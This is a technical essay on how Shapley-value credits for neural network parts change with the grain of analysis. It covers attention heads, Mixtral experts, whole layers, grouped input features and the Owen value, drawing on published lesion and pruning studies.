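An attention head copies information from earlier words of a text to the current one. Its query and key vectors determine which words it attends to, and its value vectors determine what it takes from them. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these three channels as the players in a small game inside each head. A channel is "on" if it uses activations from the original prompt, and "off" if it uses activations from a contrasting prompt, for example one that asks for the capital of Italy instead of France. The worth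 S is not accuracy but the extent to which the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Three players have only eight sets, so Saurez and colleagues can evaluate all of them and don't need to sample. For the query channel Q, the formula is

φ(Q) = 1/3 [S(Q) − S(∅)] + 1/6 [S(QK) − S(K)] + 1/6 [S(QV) − S(V)] + 1/3 [S(QKV) − S(KV)].

When GPT-2-small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the attention heads that write the name got most of their credit for the query. The heads that steer the model away from the repeated name got most of theirs for the key.

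An attention head's queries, keys and values can be treated as three players, but it is also reasonable to use two, the attention pattern and the value, because queries and keys affect the head's output only through the pattern they produce together. If a head works only when all three channels are on, the value channel gets 1/3 of the credit in the three-player game and 1/2 in the two-player game. Saurez and colleagues use the three credits as weights when they calculate how strongly earlier parts of the model influence a head, so these weights also depend on the choice of players.

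Attention heads are the next coarser unit. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) scores the 144 heads of BERT and of RoBERTa, two older language models, using gates that can remove each head from the computation. Performance is the model's accuracy, after light additional training, at picking the grammatical sentence out of two. The paper computes separate credits for 67 grammatical constructions and finds that related constructions often depend on similar heads. Removing only the ten heads with the highest credit, 7% of the total, had a large effect on accuracy for various constructions.

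Fekete and Bjerva sample random orders, but stop each order once fewer than half of the heads remain. They also stop sampling a head once they know with 90% confidence whether its credit is positive or negative. This saves computation when the aim is to find which heads help. But it would be a poor basis for a layer's summed credit, because the sum depends on the sizes of the credits and the procedure mainly determines their signs.

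*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) takes the heads within one layer as players and doesn't lesion anything to score them. The worth comes from the entropy of the heads' attention choices, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are, which the study recorded on 500 examples from a set of school mathematics problems. The study calculates dividends for pairs and triples of heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but the score it uses to choose heads for removal includes only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

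φ(i) = d({i}) + ½ × the sum of d({i, j}) over all other heads j.

Treating several heads as one player under this score would always give the group the sum of its members' credits. The two can differ only when three or more heads interact, and this score has no such interactions. The score also measures how varied a head's attention is, not how much the model depends on the head.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, define a game whose Shapley values can be calculated without sampling or lesioning. They treat a model's attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculate the maximum flow through the network. The players are token representations in the same layer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the worth of a set is the flow through its members. Since they compute the flow only once, on the complete network, each player adds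 the same amount to every set, and this amount is its Shapley credit. The proof fails if the players lie in different layers, because blocking a player upstream changes the flow downstream.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn against summing attention weights over several tokens, because how much one token helps can depend on whether another is present. They suggest redefining a player as a group of tokens. In their flow game this changes nothing, because the tokens don't interact and a group's credit is the sum of its members' credits. The flow game also can't show which tokens the model needs to predict correctly, because, as they acknowledge, total flow reflects the model's confidence rather than its correctness.

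### Experts in Mixtral

The largest model that Dixit and colleagues analysed is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight feed-forward networks called *experts*, and a router sends each token to two of them. The players are the 256 experts. They lesioned an expert by excluding its contribution from the computation, and reduced the model's numerical precision to 4 bits to save time.

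Dixit and colleagues measured performance on nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. The tests were small, with 30 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 15 sentences for each language. Wrong arithmetic answers received partial credit based on how many single-digit edits would correct them. The researchers sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders, and the computation took just under nine days on one Nvidia A100 processor.

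Averaging the credits of the eight experts in each layer gave high values in the early layers for every kind of task. For factual knowledge, the first and last layers mattered most and the middle layers mattered little, while arithmetic depended heavily on the middle layers. The experts' credits on different tasks were highly correlated in layers 0 to 5, but in layers 6 to 31 they were highly correlated only between tasks of the same kind, which suggests that the later experts are more specialised.

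The average for one early layer was much higher than for any other, and almost all of it came from a single expert. Lesioning this expert reduced accuracy by 16% from an average of 87.8%, but lesioning the layer's other seven experts together had no significant effect. Dixit and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains redundant experts.

To test this, they used the credits for arithmetic to choose which experts to remove, then measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the intact model scores about 65%. Accuracy rose slightly when they removed the expert with the lowest credit, and fell by 14% when they removed the 70 with the lowest credit. Removing a single expert with high credit lowered accuracy about as much as removing those 70, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero.

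A few experts can be decisive in other models too. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason when a few "super experts" are removed. Removing three ordinary experts from one late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, only from 8.70 to 8.71. These experiments removed chosen experts and did not compute Shapley credits, so they don't tell us how much the ordinary experts would matter if many of them were off.

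### What a layer-level game could have shown

Dixit and colleagues derived their layer profile from the game in which individual experts were the players. Each layer's value is the average credit of its eight experts, and no layer was treated as a single player. With the 32 expert layers as players, each order would have needed 32 measurements instead of 256, so 1,000 orders would have taken about one day instead of nine if each measurement took as long.

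Such a game could have shown whether layers with low averages are really unimportant. A low average can mean that none of the experts does anything useful for the task, or that they all do the same useful thing. In an extreme example of the second case, any one of a layer's eight experts is enough, and the rest of the model is one other player that is always necessary. The average credit of the eight experts is then 1/72, or about 0.014, but the layer as a single player gets 1/2. Either explanation could apply to the middle layers, which had low averages for factual knowledge.

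The results for the layer with the dominant expert do not include a lesion of all eight experts at once. Lesioning the other seven did no significant harm, so the layer does not need them while the dominant expert is intact. But they may partly compensate when it is off, in which case the damage from lesioning it alone would understate what the layer contributes. If lesioning the whole layer did the same 16% damage, there would be no sign of such compensation. If it did much more, the seven would be substitutes for the dominant expert, and the layer would probably get more credit as one player than its experts would get in total as separate players.

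### Modules and whole layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, ran a coarser game on the same model, Mixtral, and on Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They divide each layer into two players: the attention module, which contains all the heads, and the feed-forward module, which in Mixtral is the whole set of eight experts. They call each module a "layer", so their Mixtral game has 64 players, although the model has 32 complete layers. They measure performance by accuracy on six sets of questions about reading comprehension, science and common sense.

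The three modules with the highest credit got 29.1% of the total in the smaller Llama model, 37.0% in the larger one and 37.5% in Mixtral. These modules, which Zhang and colleagues call cornerstone layers, are always near the input. Lesioning one of them reduced accuracy by an average of 29.3%, 36.7% and 23.5% in the three models, respectively, while lesioning any other module reduced it by between 0.9% and 1.6%. The Llama models often fell to the level of random guessing after a cornerstone layer was lesioned, but Mixtral stayed above it in five of the six tasks.

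For Mixtral, the table of cornerstone layers lists the first attention module and the expert modules of layers 0 and 1, although a sentence in the text seems to put the second of these expert modules in layer 3. Dixit and colleagues also count from zero and found their dominant expert in the "first" layer, which they say is not the input layer, so the two studies probably agree on layer 1. We can't infer from this whether the other seven experts in that layer are substitutes, because the studies use different tasks and measure credit differently.

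The sampling used by Zhang and colleagues differs greatly from the Shapley formula. They remove at most four modules at a time, and only neighbouring ones. By their formula, this requires about 250 evaluations for 64 players instead of 2^64. They argue that a model with many modules missing performs at chance, so further marginal contributions are close to zero. They acknowledge that leaving out these contributions inflates the estimates, but claim that it preserves their order.

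The order can change, however, if modules can replace one another. If five modules do the same job and any one of them is enough, removing up to four has no effect, so experiments with at most four lesions give all five zero credit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modules outside the cornerstones may overlap in function. Their sampling would miss much of this overlap, especially between modules that are far apart.

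Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, treat each complete layer, including its attention and feed-forward modules, as one player. They aim to reduce the computation needed to run models by deleting the layers with the lowest credit. The worth of a set of layers is the original model's perplexity divided by the perplexity of the model that keeps only those layers. They measure this worth on ten text excerpts for a sample of sets of different sizes, train a small network to predict it for other sets, and estimate the credits from the predictions.

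They also show why the credits of single layers may not be enough for choosing a group of layers to delete. In one model, layers 27 and 10 did the least damage when deleted alone. Deleting both raised perplexity to 15.4535, while deleting layers 10 and 11 raised it only to 15.4279. Retesting the layers after the first deletion led to the same inferior pair. The difference is small, but it occurred with just two layers, and the method is meant for deleting up to twelve.

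Ding and colleagues deleted twelve layers from LLaMA-2-7B and got a perplexity of 38.1 on a collection of Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for the best competing method. On the newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they got 304.5, much worse than the same competitor's 126.9, though they did better on two other text collections. Layer credits are therefore a useful guide to which layers can be deleted, but they don't always identify the best group.

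*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same game as Ding and colleagues. Its players are complete layers, and a set's worth is 1 divided by perplexity, with the empty set at 0. According to the paper, exact credits for a 32-layer model take 32 × 2^32 evaluations, about 137 billion. On the same text, this worth equals Ding and colleagues' worth divided by a constant, the original model's perplexity. Exact credits would therefore rank the layers in the same order in both games, and any disagreement between the two rankings would come from the approximations. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' credits, because their players and performance measure are both different.

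| Study | Players | What happens to a part that is off | Performance measure | Sets evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saurez and colleagues | 3 channels of one head | Uses activations from another prompt | Direction of the head's output | All 8 |
| Dixit and colleagues, digits | 5 to 200 neurons | Output set to zero | Accuracy | Random orders |
| Ghorbani and Zou | 17,216 filters | Output fixed at its average | Accuracy and others | Random orders, cut short |
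| Fekete and Bjerva | 144 heads | Gate closed | Accuracy on grammar | Random orders, at least half the heads intact |
| Dixit and colleagues, Mixtral | 256 experts | Contribution excluded | Accuracy on nine tasks | 1,000 random orders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward modules | Bypassed | Accuracy on six question sets | Up to four neighbouring modules off |
| Ding and colleagues | Whole layers | Deleted | Ratio of perplexities | Sample of sets, others predicted |

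### When a layer lesion differs from lesioning all its units

Adding up the credits from one row of this table and comparing them with those from another works only if the coarse game is the merged game of the fine one. In particular, switching off a layer as a block must leave the same network as switching off all of its units together, and the lesions in the table don't guarantee this.

Most modern language models have *skip connections*, which carry a module's input past the module and add it to the output. If the module computes f(x), the next part of the network receives f(x) + x. Zhang and colleagues remove a module by deleting f and keeping the skip connection, so the next part receives x. Setting all of the module's outputs to zero has the same result. But if we fix every unit at its average output, as Ghorbani and Zou do, the next part receives x plus a constant. In a network without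 skip connections, like the digit classifier, a layer with all its units set to zero passes on no information about the input.

Zhang and colleagues keep the skip connections because the model would probably break down completely without them. Such a breakdown would also make the credits useless. If removing any one layer reduced performance to zero, only the full set would have a nonzero dividend, and each of the n layers would get the same credit, 1/n.

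The wrong lesion can reverse the apparent effect of merging units into a layer. In the either-unit network, the two units of layer A have a summed credit of 1/3, and the layer has a group credit of 1/2. Suppose an analyst who scores whole layers bypasses A instead of silencing its units, and b alone then achieves half of the full performance. Layer A adds 0 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its credit is 1/4. The analyst would conclude that merging lowers the layer's credit from 1/3 to 1/4, when merging actually raises the credit to 1/2.

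The effect of lesioning an expert also depends on the router. If one expert is off, the router may send that expert's tokens to the next-best expert, or it may still pick the missing expert, so that the tokens lose part of their processing. Dixit and colleagues say they exclude the expert's contribution, which fits either version. This difference can greatly change the credits of the experts, but it doesn't affect a game between whole layers, because there all eight experts are on or off together and the router never has to choose among a partial set.

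Suppose the rest of the model is one other player that is always necessary. If rerouting lets any single expert do the whole job, the summed credit of the eight experts is 1/9. If there is no rerouting and the layer fails unless all eight are intact, the sum is 8/9. Treating the eight experts as one player gives that player a credit of 1/2 in both cases. Real routers will be somewhere in between, but two studies of the same model with different rules for rerouting could both be correct and report very different expert credits.

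An analyst can check for these mismatches with little computation by switching off all of a layer's units at once, then switching off the layer as a block, and comparing the performance of the two networks. The comparison should be made first with everything else intact and then with a few random sets of other layers off. If the results differ, part of any difference between the two credits comes from how the parts were switched off, not from whether the players are units or layers.

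### Averages and indices that change with the number of players

Even with matching lesions, some common summaries of credit depend on the number of players. Ranking Mixtral's layers by their experts' average credit gives the same order as ranking them by summed credit, because every layer has eight experts. The two rankings can differ when layers have different numbers of units. If ten units in one layer share a summed credit of 0.4 and two units in another share 0.2, the first layer has the higher sum but the second has the higher average (0.1 compared with 0.04). The same problem affects comparisons between models. The last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B have more than a hundred experts each, so a layer there with the same summed credit as a Mixtral layer would have an average less than a tenth as large.

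Dixit and colleagues also use an *index of distributed computation*, which is meant to show how evenly a network spreads its work. They square each player's credit c(i), divide by the sum of all the squares to get a share p(i), and calculate

D = −[the sum of p(i) × log p(i)] / log N,

where N is the number of players. D is 1 if all credits are equal in size and 0 if one player has all the credit. They found that D was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which is only a straight line, and that D fell as they added neurons to the hidden layer. It fell more in networks with a penalty on the weights.

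Dividing by log N is meant to make D independent of the number of neurons, but it does so only if the credit stays evenly spread across all of them. Suppose 20 neurons share all the credit equally and the others contribute nothing. Then D is log 20 / log N, which is 0.77 with 50 neurons and 0.57 with 200. A lower D in a larger network therefore doesn't show that fewer neurons contribute. Comparisons between digits or training regimes are safer if the networks have the same size.

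Changing the grain can raise or lower D, even if the parts don't interact and each group's credit is the sum of its members' credits. For example, D is 0.5 for four units with credits 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Grouping the two working units together and the two idle units together gives groups with credits of 1 and 0, and D falls to 0. Pairing each working unit with an idle one gives both groups a credit of 1/2, and D rises to 1.

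The share of credit held by the top three players, which Zhang and colleagues report, also depends on how the network is divided into players. Their games on Mixtral and the smaller Llama model both have 64 players, so the shares of 37.5% and 29.1% are comparable. The larger Llama model has 160 modules as players. If credit were spread equally, three players would hold 1.9% of it in that game, compared with 4.7% in a 64-player game. Credit in the larger model, where the top three hold 37.0%, is therefore more uneven than a direct comparison with the smaller model's 29.1% suggests. These shares would change again if whole layers were the players, because the top three in all three models include the first attention module and the first feed-forward module, which belong to the same layer.

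## How much does the answer change when one system is scored both ways?

To isolate the effect of the choice of units, an analyst has to score the same system under each choice, with the same performance measure and the same way of switching parts off. Researchers have done this for the input features of prediction models, such as the age of a driver or the value of a car. No published study appears to have done it for the parts of a trained neural network. The experiments on networks compare lesions of whole sets with lesions of single parts. This comparison reveals the interactions that cause a difference in credit but doesn't measure the difference.

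### When the players are input features

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, explain individual predictions. Their players are a model's input features, and the model itself stays intact. The worth of a set of features is the prediction that one would expect from knowing only their values:

v(S) = E[f(x) | the features in S have their observed values] − E[f(x)]

Here f is the model, x is the list of features, and E is the average over the population. (Jullum and colleagues don't subtract the second term, but this doesn't change the credits.) Switching a feature off therefore means treating its value as unknown, and the known features then give information about that value.

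Jullum and colleagues divide the features into groups and apply the Shapley formula with the groups as players. They call the result *groupShapley*, and it is the group credit in a game where all the groups merge at once. They compare it with *post-grouped Shapley*, the summed credit. Names vary in this literature. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), for example, uses "trivial group explainer" for a score built from the credits of single features and "quotient game" for the merged game.

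The two credits are equal if the model is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group, and the features of each group are statistically independent of those in every other group. No group then interacts with the others, so both credits equal the worth of the group alone. Jullum and colleagues note that these conditions rarely hold in practice, and that the credits can also agree without them.

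A main reason to group features is to reduce computation. The exact formula for one player has 2^(M−1) terms with M features, but only 2^(G−1) with G groups. Putting 50 features into 5 groups therefore cuts the number of terms by a factor of 2^45, or more than 10^13. Most people who score network parts sample random orders instead, and for them the saving is only tenfold. Grouping doesn't always make the exact calculation practical. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas put 4,834 genes into 23 groups to predict bowel disease, and still sampled 5,000 combinations of groups instead of using all 8.4 million.

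In their simulations, Jullum and colleagues drew ten features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and divided them either into three groups (of four, four and two features) or into five pairs. For each of 100 test cases, they computed both credits for each group and averaged the absolute differences over the groups. They scaled every model's predictions to a standard deviation of 1 and estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws. They plot the differences as boxplots on a logarithmic scale, which show the directions better than the sizes.

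The first experiment used linear models and the second used sums of cosines. Each model had one version without interactions, one with interactions between features in the same group, and one with interactions between features in different groups. An interaction between features a and b was a multiple of ab in the linear models and ab + ab² + a²b in the cosine models. Every pair of features had the same correlation, which was 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9.

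| Model | Interactions | Difference at zero correlation | Effect of more correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | Near zero | Difference grows |
| Linear | Within groups | Near zero | Difference grows |
| Linear | Between groups | Near zero | Difference grows |
| Cosines | None | Near zero | Difference grows |
| Cosines | Within groups | Near zero | Difference grows |
| Cosines | Between groups | Large | Little change |

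The third experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups, using the two models with interactions inside the groups. The differences were small when the correlation between groups was small, however strongly the members of a group depended on one another. Any increase in the correlation between groups raised the differences with three groups, but only a strong correlation raised them with five pairs.

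The linear models also had larger differences with three groups than with five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that putting more features in a group makes the summed credit more variable. Another possible reason is the number of triples with two members in one group and one outside it, which are the smallest sets whose dividends can make the two credits differ. Of the 120 triples that ten features form, the three groups split 80 this way and the five pairs split only 40.

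### Interactions in the model and dependence in the data

The two conditions can fail separately, and only the first has a direct counterpart in a lesion experiment. When a model isn't a sum over groups, its inputs interact, much as the units of a network do. When the features are independent, a product of two features has nonzero dividends only for that pair and its subsets. Dividends for sets of one or two features never make the two credits differ, so it makes sense that the credits agree at zero correlation in the linear model with interactions between groups.

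The exact difference at zero correlation is also zero for the cosine model with interactions between groups, because each of its interaction terms involves only two features. Jullum and colleagues nevertheless report a large difference. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because the difference was close to zero for the model with the same kind of interactions inside the groups. The published formula may not match the model they simulated. This difference, the largest they report, is therefore poor evidence that pairwise interactions between groups matter.

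The scores would differ for a product of three independent features with mean 0 if two of them were grouped. The only dividend is shared by all three features, so the pair gets less credit as one unit than as two, as in the both-units network.

Dependence between features in the data can make the two scores differ even when the model has no interactions. Suppose a model outputs feature 3 and ignores features 1 and 2, which form a group. All three features have mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation ρ with one another, and all equal 1 for the input being explained. Knowing feature 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to ρ, and knowing both 1 and 2 raises it to 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The credits of features 1 and 2 scored separately add up to ρ²/(3(1 + ρ)) more than the credit they get when scored as one unit.

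| Correlation ρ | Summed credit of features 1 and 2 | Group credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.091 | −0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.254 | 0.231 | −0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0.508 | 0.412 | −0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.616 | 0.474 | −0.142 |

The model never uses features 1 and 2, so their credit comes entirely from the information they carry about feature 3. In a lesion game, a unit whose output no later part uses is a null player and gets no credit at any grain. A lesion sets a unit's output regardless of what the other units are doing, rather than estimating it from the intact ones, so a strong correlation between two units' outputs doesn't by itself make them interact.

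Some researchers score input features in a way closer to a lesion, replacing an unknown feature with random draws from its overall distribution, regardless of the known features. Jullum and colleagues object that this ignores the dependence between features. But in such a game, the summed credits for a linear model without interactions would equal the group credits at every correlation. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that a group's summed credit may differ between the two kinds of game. The growing differences in the first simulation therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for networks.

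### A category split into columns

Many models can't use a category such as marital status directly, so analysts replace it with yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value except one. They commonly add up the columns' credits to get a credit for marital status. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) compared this sum on real data with the credit the columns receive as a group. They also prove, for a model with one numerical and one categorical input, that the group credit equals the credit the original category would have had as a single feature, while the sum generally differs from it.

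In an artificial example, the sum often had a different sign from the credit of the original category, and the credit of the numerical inputs also changed. Amoukou and colleagues then trained a random forest with 86% test accuracy on four categories from United States census data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Across 5,000 randomly chosen people, switching between the sum and the group credit changed the ranking of the four categories in 10% of cases. For one person, education was important according to the sum but unimportant according to the group credit. Amoukou and colleagues caution that the share of changed rankings could be higher or lower on other data.

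They conclude that summing the columns is wrong. Their case is strong because the category existed before anyone split it, and because no one can have two marital statuses at once, so some combinations of columns describe no possible person. A layer and its neurons are different because both are real parts of the network, which can run with any combination of neurons switched off.

In their later paper, Jullum and colleagues write that they know of no general result that converts feature credits into group credits or the reverse. The small examples show that no such result is possible, so an analyst who wants both kinds of credit must make new measurements. Each unit has a credit of 1/3 in the both-units network and also in a network whose three units each add a third independently, but any two units have a group credit of 1/2 in the first network and 2/3 in the second. Group credits don't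 determine unit credits either, because the either-unit and both-units networks have the same credits for whole layers but different credits for units.

### Lesions of sets in language models

The two studies of Mixtral come closest to scoring one network at two unit sizes, but they also differ in their tasks, lesions and sampling. The experiments described below are relevant because they measure how parts interact, though they don't compute Shapley credits.

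*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported that some of GPT-2-small's attention heads act as backup when the model completes a sentence with a name, and Gong and colleagues later measured this effect. The feed-forward layers showed a similar pattern. Lesioning any one of them except the first left the model still able to do the task well, but lesioning all of them after the first made it unable to do the task.

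This could mean that the later feed-forward layers replace one another, or that each contributes a little and the model fails once it has lost enough of these contributions. The performance measure determines whether the second case counts as an interaction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most effects add up in *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and accuracy doesn't change until the right answer gains or loses first place.

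For example, suppose three units each add 1 to the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one, and an analyst groups two of them. Measured by the margin, the units don't interact, and the pair gets 2/3 of the credit whether it is treated as two units or as one. If the analyst instead counts an answer as right once the margin reaches 1, 2 or 3, the two units' separate credits still add up to 2/3, but the pair treated as one unit gets 1/2, 1 or 1/2, respectively. The scoring rule alone causes this difference. Dixit and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and most of the other studies in the previous section measured accuracy, so part of any difference between grains in their networks could come from the scoring rule.

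Interactions also appear in logits. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred next word fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to that logit, since later layers would also lose useful input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

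This happened because a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and because late feed-forward layers, which normally push the preferred word's logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of what the lesion removed. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can't be the only cause of this backup, as the model was trained without it. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

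McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate for its loss. The Shapley value gives credit to both, and the amount depends on how the network is divided into units. Suppose layer A adds 1 to the performance, layer B adds 0.7 when A is off and nothing when A is on, and neither can work without an earlier layer. Removing A alone lowers performance by 0.3, and removing B alone has no effect. A and B receive a total credit of 0.38 when scored separately and 0.50 when merged into one unit, an increase of 0.12. If B instead cancelled 70% of A's output, merging them would raise their credit by the same amount, so the increase alone doesn't show whether B backs up A or cancels it.

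Many language models rescale the combined output of their layers before they compute the logits, and this rescaling can partly compensate for a lesion without any special parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could respond to the lesion. Across many layers, the rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although the results varied a lot. Because the rescaling depends on everything the model has added up so far, it links every part to every other part. The two credits are therefore unlikely to agree exactly in such a model, even if the analyst measures performance in logits.

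In the reverse experiment, researchers corrupt a model's input and then restore the normal activity of chosen layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that restoring several neighbouring feed-forward layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than summing the effects of restoring them one at a time. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) restores two or four neighbouring layers at once in models that read values from bar charts. It treats the joint effect as a separate measurement because that effect is neither the sum nor the average of the single-layer effects.

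If two layers' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, they need each other in a restoration experiment but can replace each other in a lesion experiment. The difference between the pair's credit as one merged unit and its total credit as two separate units depends on how the layers' interaction changes as the rest of the network is restored. Running both experiments on the same pair would show the interaction near the beginning and end of that process. If the layers need each other at the beginning and can replace each other at the end, merging them will probably raise their credit.

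### Circuits scored by component and by connection

A *circuit* is the part of a network that researchers think performs a particular task. They can describe it as a list of components, such as attention heads, or as a list of connections between components. To test a circuit, they lesion everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's performance remains. In a lesion game, this score is the worth of the circuit's players divided by the worth of all the players.

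Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's score depends on how finely the network is divided for lesioning. In the original analysis of name completion in GPT-2-small, the circuit was listed as connections but tested by lesioning whole components, and it kept 87% of the margin between the right and the wrong name. When Miller and colleagues lesioned connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. In the version closest to the original description, which also specified positions in the sentence, the median score was well over 100%.

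Lesioning a component has the same effect as lesioning all its outgoing connections, if both lesions use the same replacement values. The game between components is then the game between connections with each component's outgoing connections merged into one player. But testing a circuit by whole components leaves every connection among them intact, including those the circuit doesn't list, while testing it by connections also cuts the unlisted ones. If cutting these raises the score, they were lowering the margin on balance, which a test on whole components can't show.

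The direction isn't the same for every circuit. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in a small model that completes the documentation of computer code, replacing activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. They write that a test on connections with this replacement might have made the circuit's discoverers trust it significantly less than their own test on components did, but that a test on connections using average activity might have made them trust it more.

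The replacement values can even decide whether a connection matters. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, which the model needs. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity from another input leaves the information unchanged, so the connection is essential in one game and a null player in the other. For this reason, they recommend testing a circuit at the grain used to describe it and stating exactly how the lesion works.

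Scores also vary widely from prompt to prompt. For name completion, the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave much higher scores than computing one percentage from the average margins. A comparison of Shapley credits at two grains would have to use the same prompts and the same averaging method for both, or these effects could be mistaken for an effect of the grain.

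## How does the Owen value make member credits add up to group credit?

An analyst who reports credits for both neurons and layers usually wants each layer's credit to equal the sum of its neurons' credits. Shapley credits rarely add up this way, because the neurons' credits come from one game and the layers' credits from another. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a rule that keeps the layers' credits from the merged game and gives the neurons in each layer new credits that add up to that layer's credit.

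### Restoring one group at a time

The analyst first chooses a *partition*, which puts every player into exactly one group. As with the Shapley value, the players return one at a time to a fully lesioned network, but once one member of a group has returned, the rest of the group must return before any outsider does (Kamijo, 2007, *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*). A player's *Owen value* is its marginal contribution averaged over the orders that meet this condition.

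If the layers of the example networks are the groups, {a1, a2} is one group and {b} is the other. Four of the six orders keep a1 and a2 together. The other two, (a1, b, a2) and (a2, b, a1), are excluded because b comes between the two units of layer A.

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, give the closed formula. Let the partition have m groups, and let player i belong to group G, which has g members. Then

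Ow(i) = Σ over Q, Σ over S of [q!(m − q − 1)!/m!] × [s!(g − s − 1)!/g!] × [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)].

Here Q is the set of all players in q groups other than G, and S is a set of s members of G that doesn't include i. The sum runs over every such Q and S. The first weight is the probability that exactly the groups in Q return before G when the groups return in random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S return before i when the members of G return in random order.

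For a1 in the either-unit network, with layers as groups, there are two possible Qs (nothing, or b) and two possible Ss (nothing, or a2). Each of the four combinations has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Restoring a1 makes the network work in only one of them, where b is intact and a2 is off, so the Owen value of a1 is 1/4.

*The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) explains that Owen's rule also amounts to using the Shapley value twice. The groups first play the merged game. Then the members of each group play a second game, in which a subset of members is worth the Shapley credit the group would get in the merged game if its other members were always off. The members' Shapley credits in this second game are their Owen values. In the either-unit network, a1 without a2 would share the performance equally with b, so {a1} is worth 1/2.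 By the same argument, {a2} and the whole layer are each worth 1/2. The two units split the layer's 1/2 equally, so each gets 1/4.

The two-step Shapley value also works in two stages, but it uses a different game inside the group, and its results can be different.

### Why the credits add up

In any permitted order, groups stay together, so the players that return before the first member of a group G form a set P of complete groups. The members of G then return one after another, and performance changes from v(P) to v(P ∪ G). Each member gets the change that its own return brings, so the members' changes add up to v(P ∪ G) − v(P), whatever order they return in. This sum is the marginal contribution of G when it acts as one player in the merged game.

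Every order of the groups appears in the same number of permitted orders, because the number of ways to arrange the members inside the groups doesn't depend on the order of the groups. Averaging v(P ∪ G) − v(P) over the permitted orders therefore gives the same result as averaging it over all orders of the groups. That average is the Shapley credit of G in the merged game, so the members' Owen values add up to the group credit.

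The cancellation is easy to see in the formula when each group has two members. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) attributes a change in an alarm score to the nodes of a system, each with two component players, F and Q. For any set P of other complete nodes, F gets half of v(P ∪ F) − v(P) plus half of v(P ∪ F ∪ Q) − v(P ∪ Q). Q gets the same with F and Q swapped. When the two credits are added, v(P ∪ F) and v(P ∪ Q) cancel, leaving v(P ∪ F ∪ Q) − v(P), the contribution of the whole node.

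Member credits add up to group credit only for the groups in the chosen partition. With layers as groups in the either-unit network, the Owen values of a1 and b are 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3/4. But the group credit of {a1, b} is 1, because those two units can do everything without a2. For their credits to add up to 1, a1 and b have to be in one group, which raises b's value to 3/4 and lowers a2's to 0.

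Dividends show where the new credits differ from the old ones. The Shapley value divides d(T) equally among the players in T. The Owen value divides it equally among the groups that have a member in T, and then each group's share equally among its members in T:

Ow(i) = the sum of d(T) / (q(T) × k) over all sets T that contain i,

where q(T) is the number of groups with a member in T and k is the number of members of i's own group in T. Adding up the shares of a group's members gives d(T)/q(T), the group's share in the merged game, which is a second proof that the sums agree.

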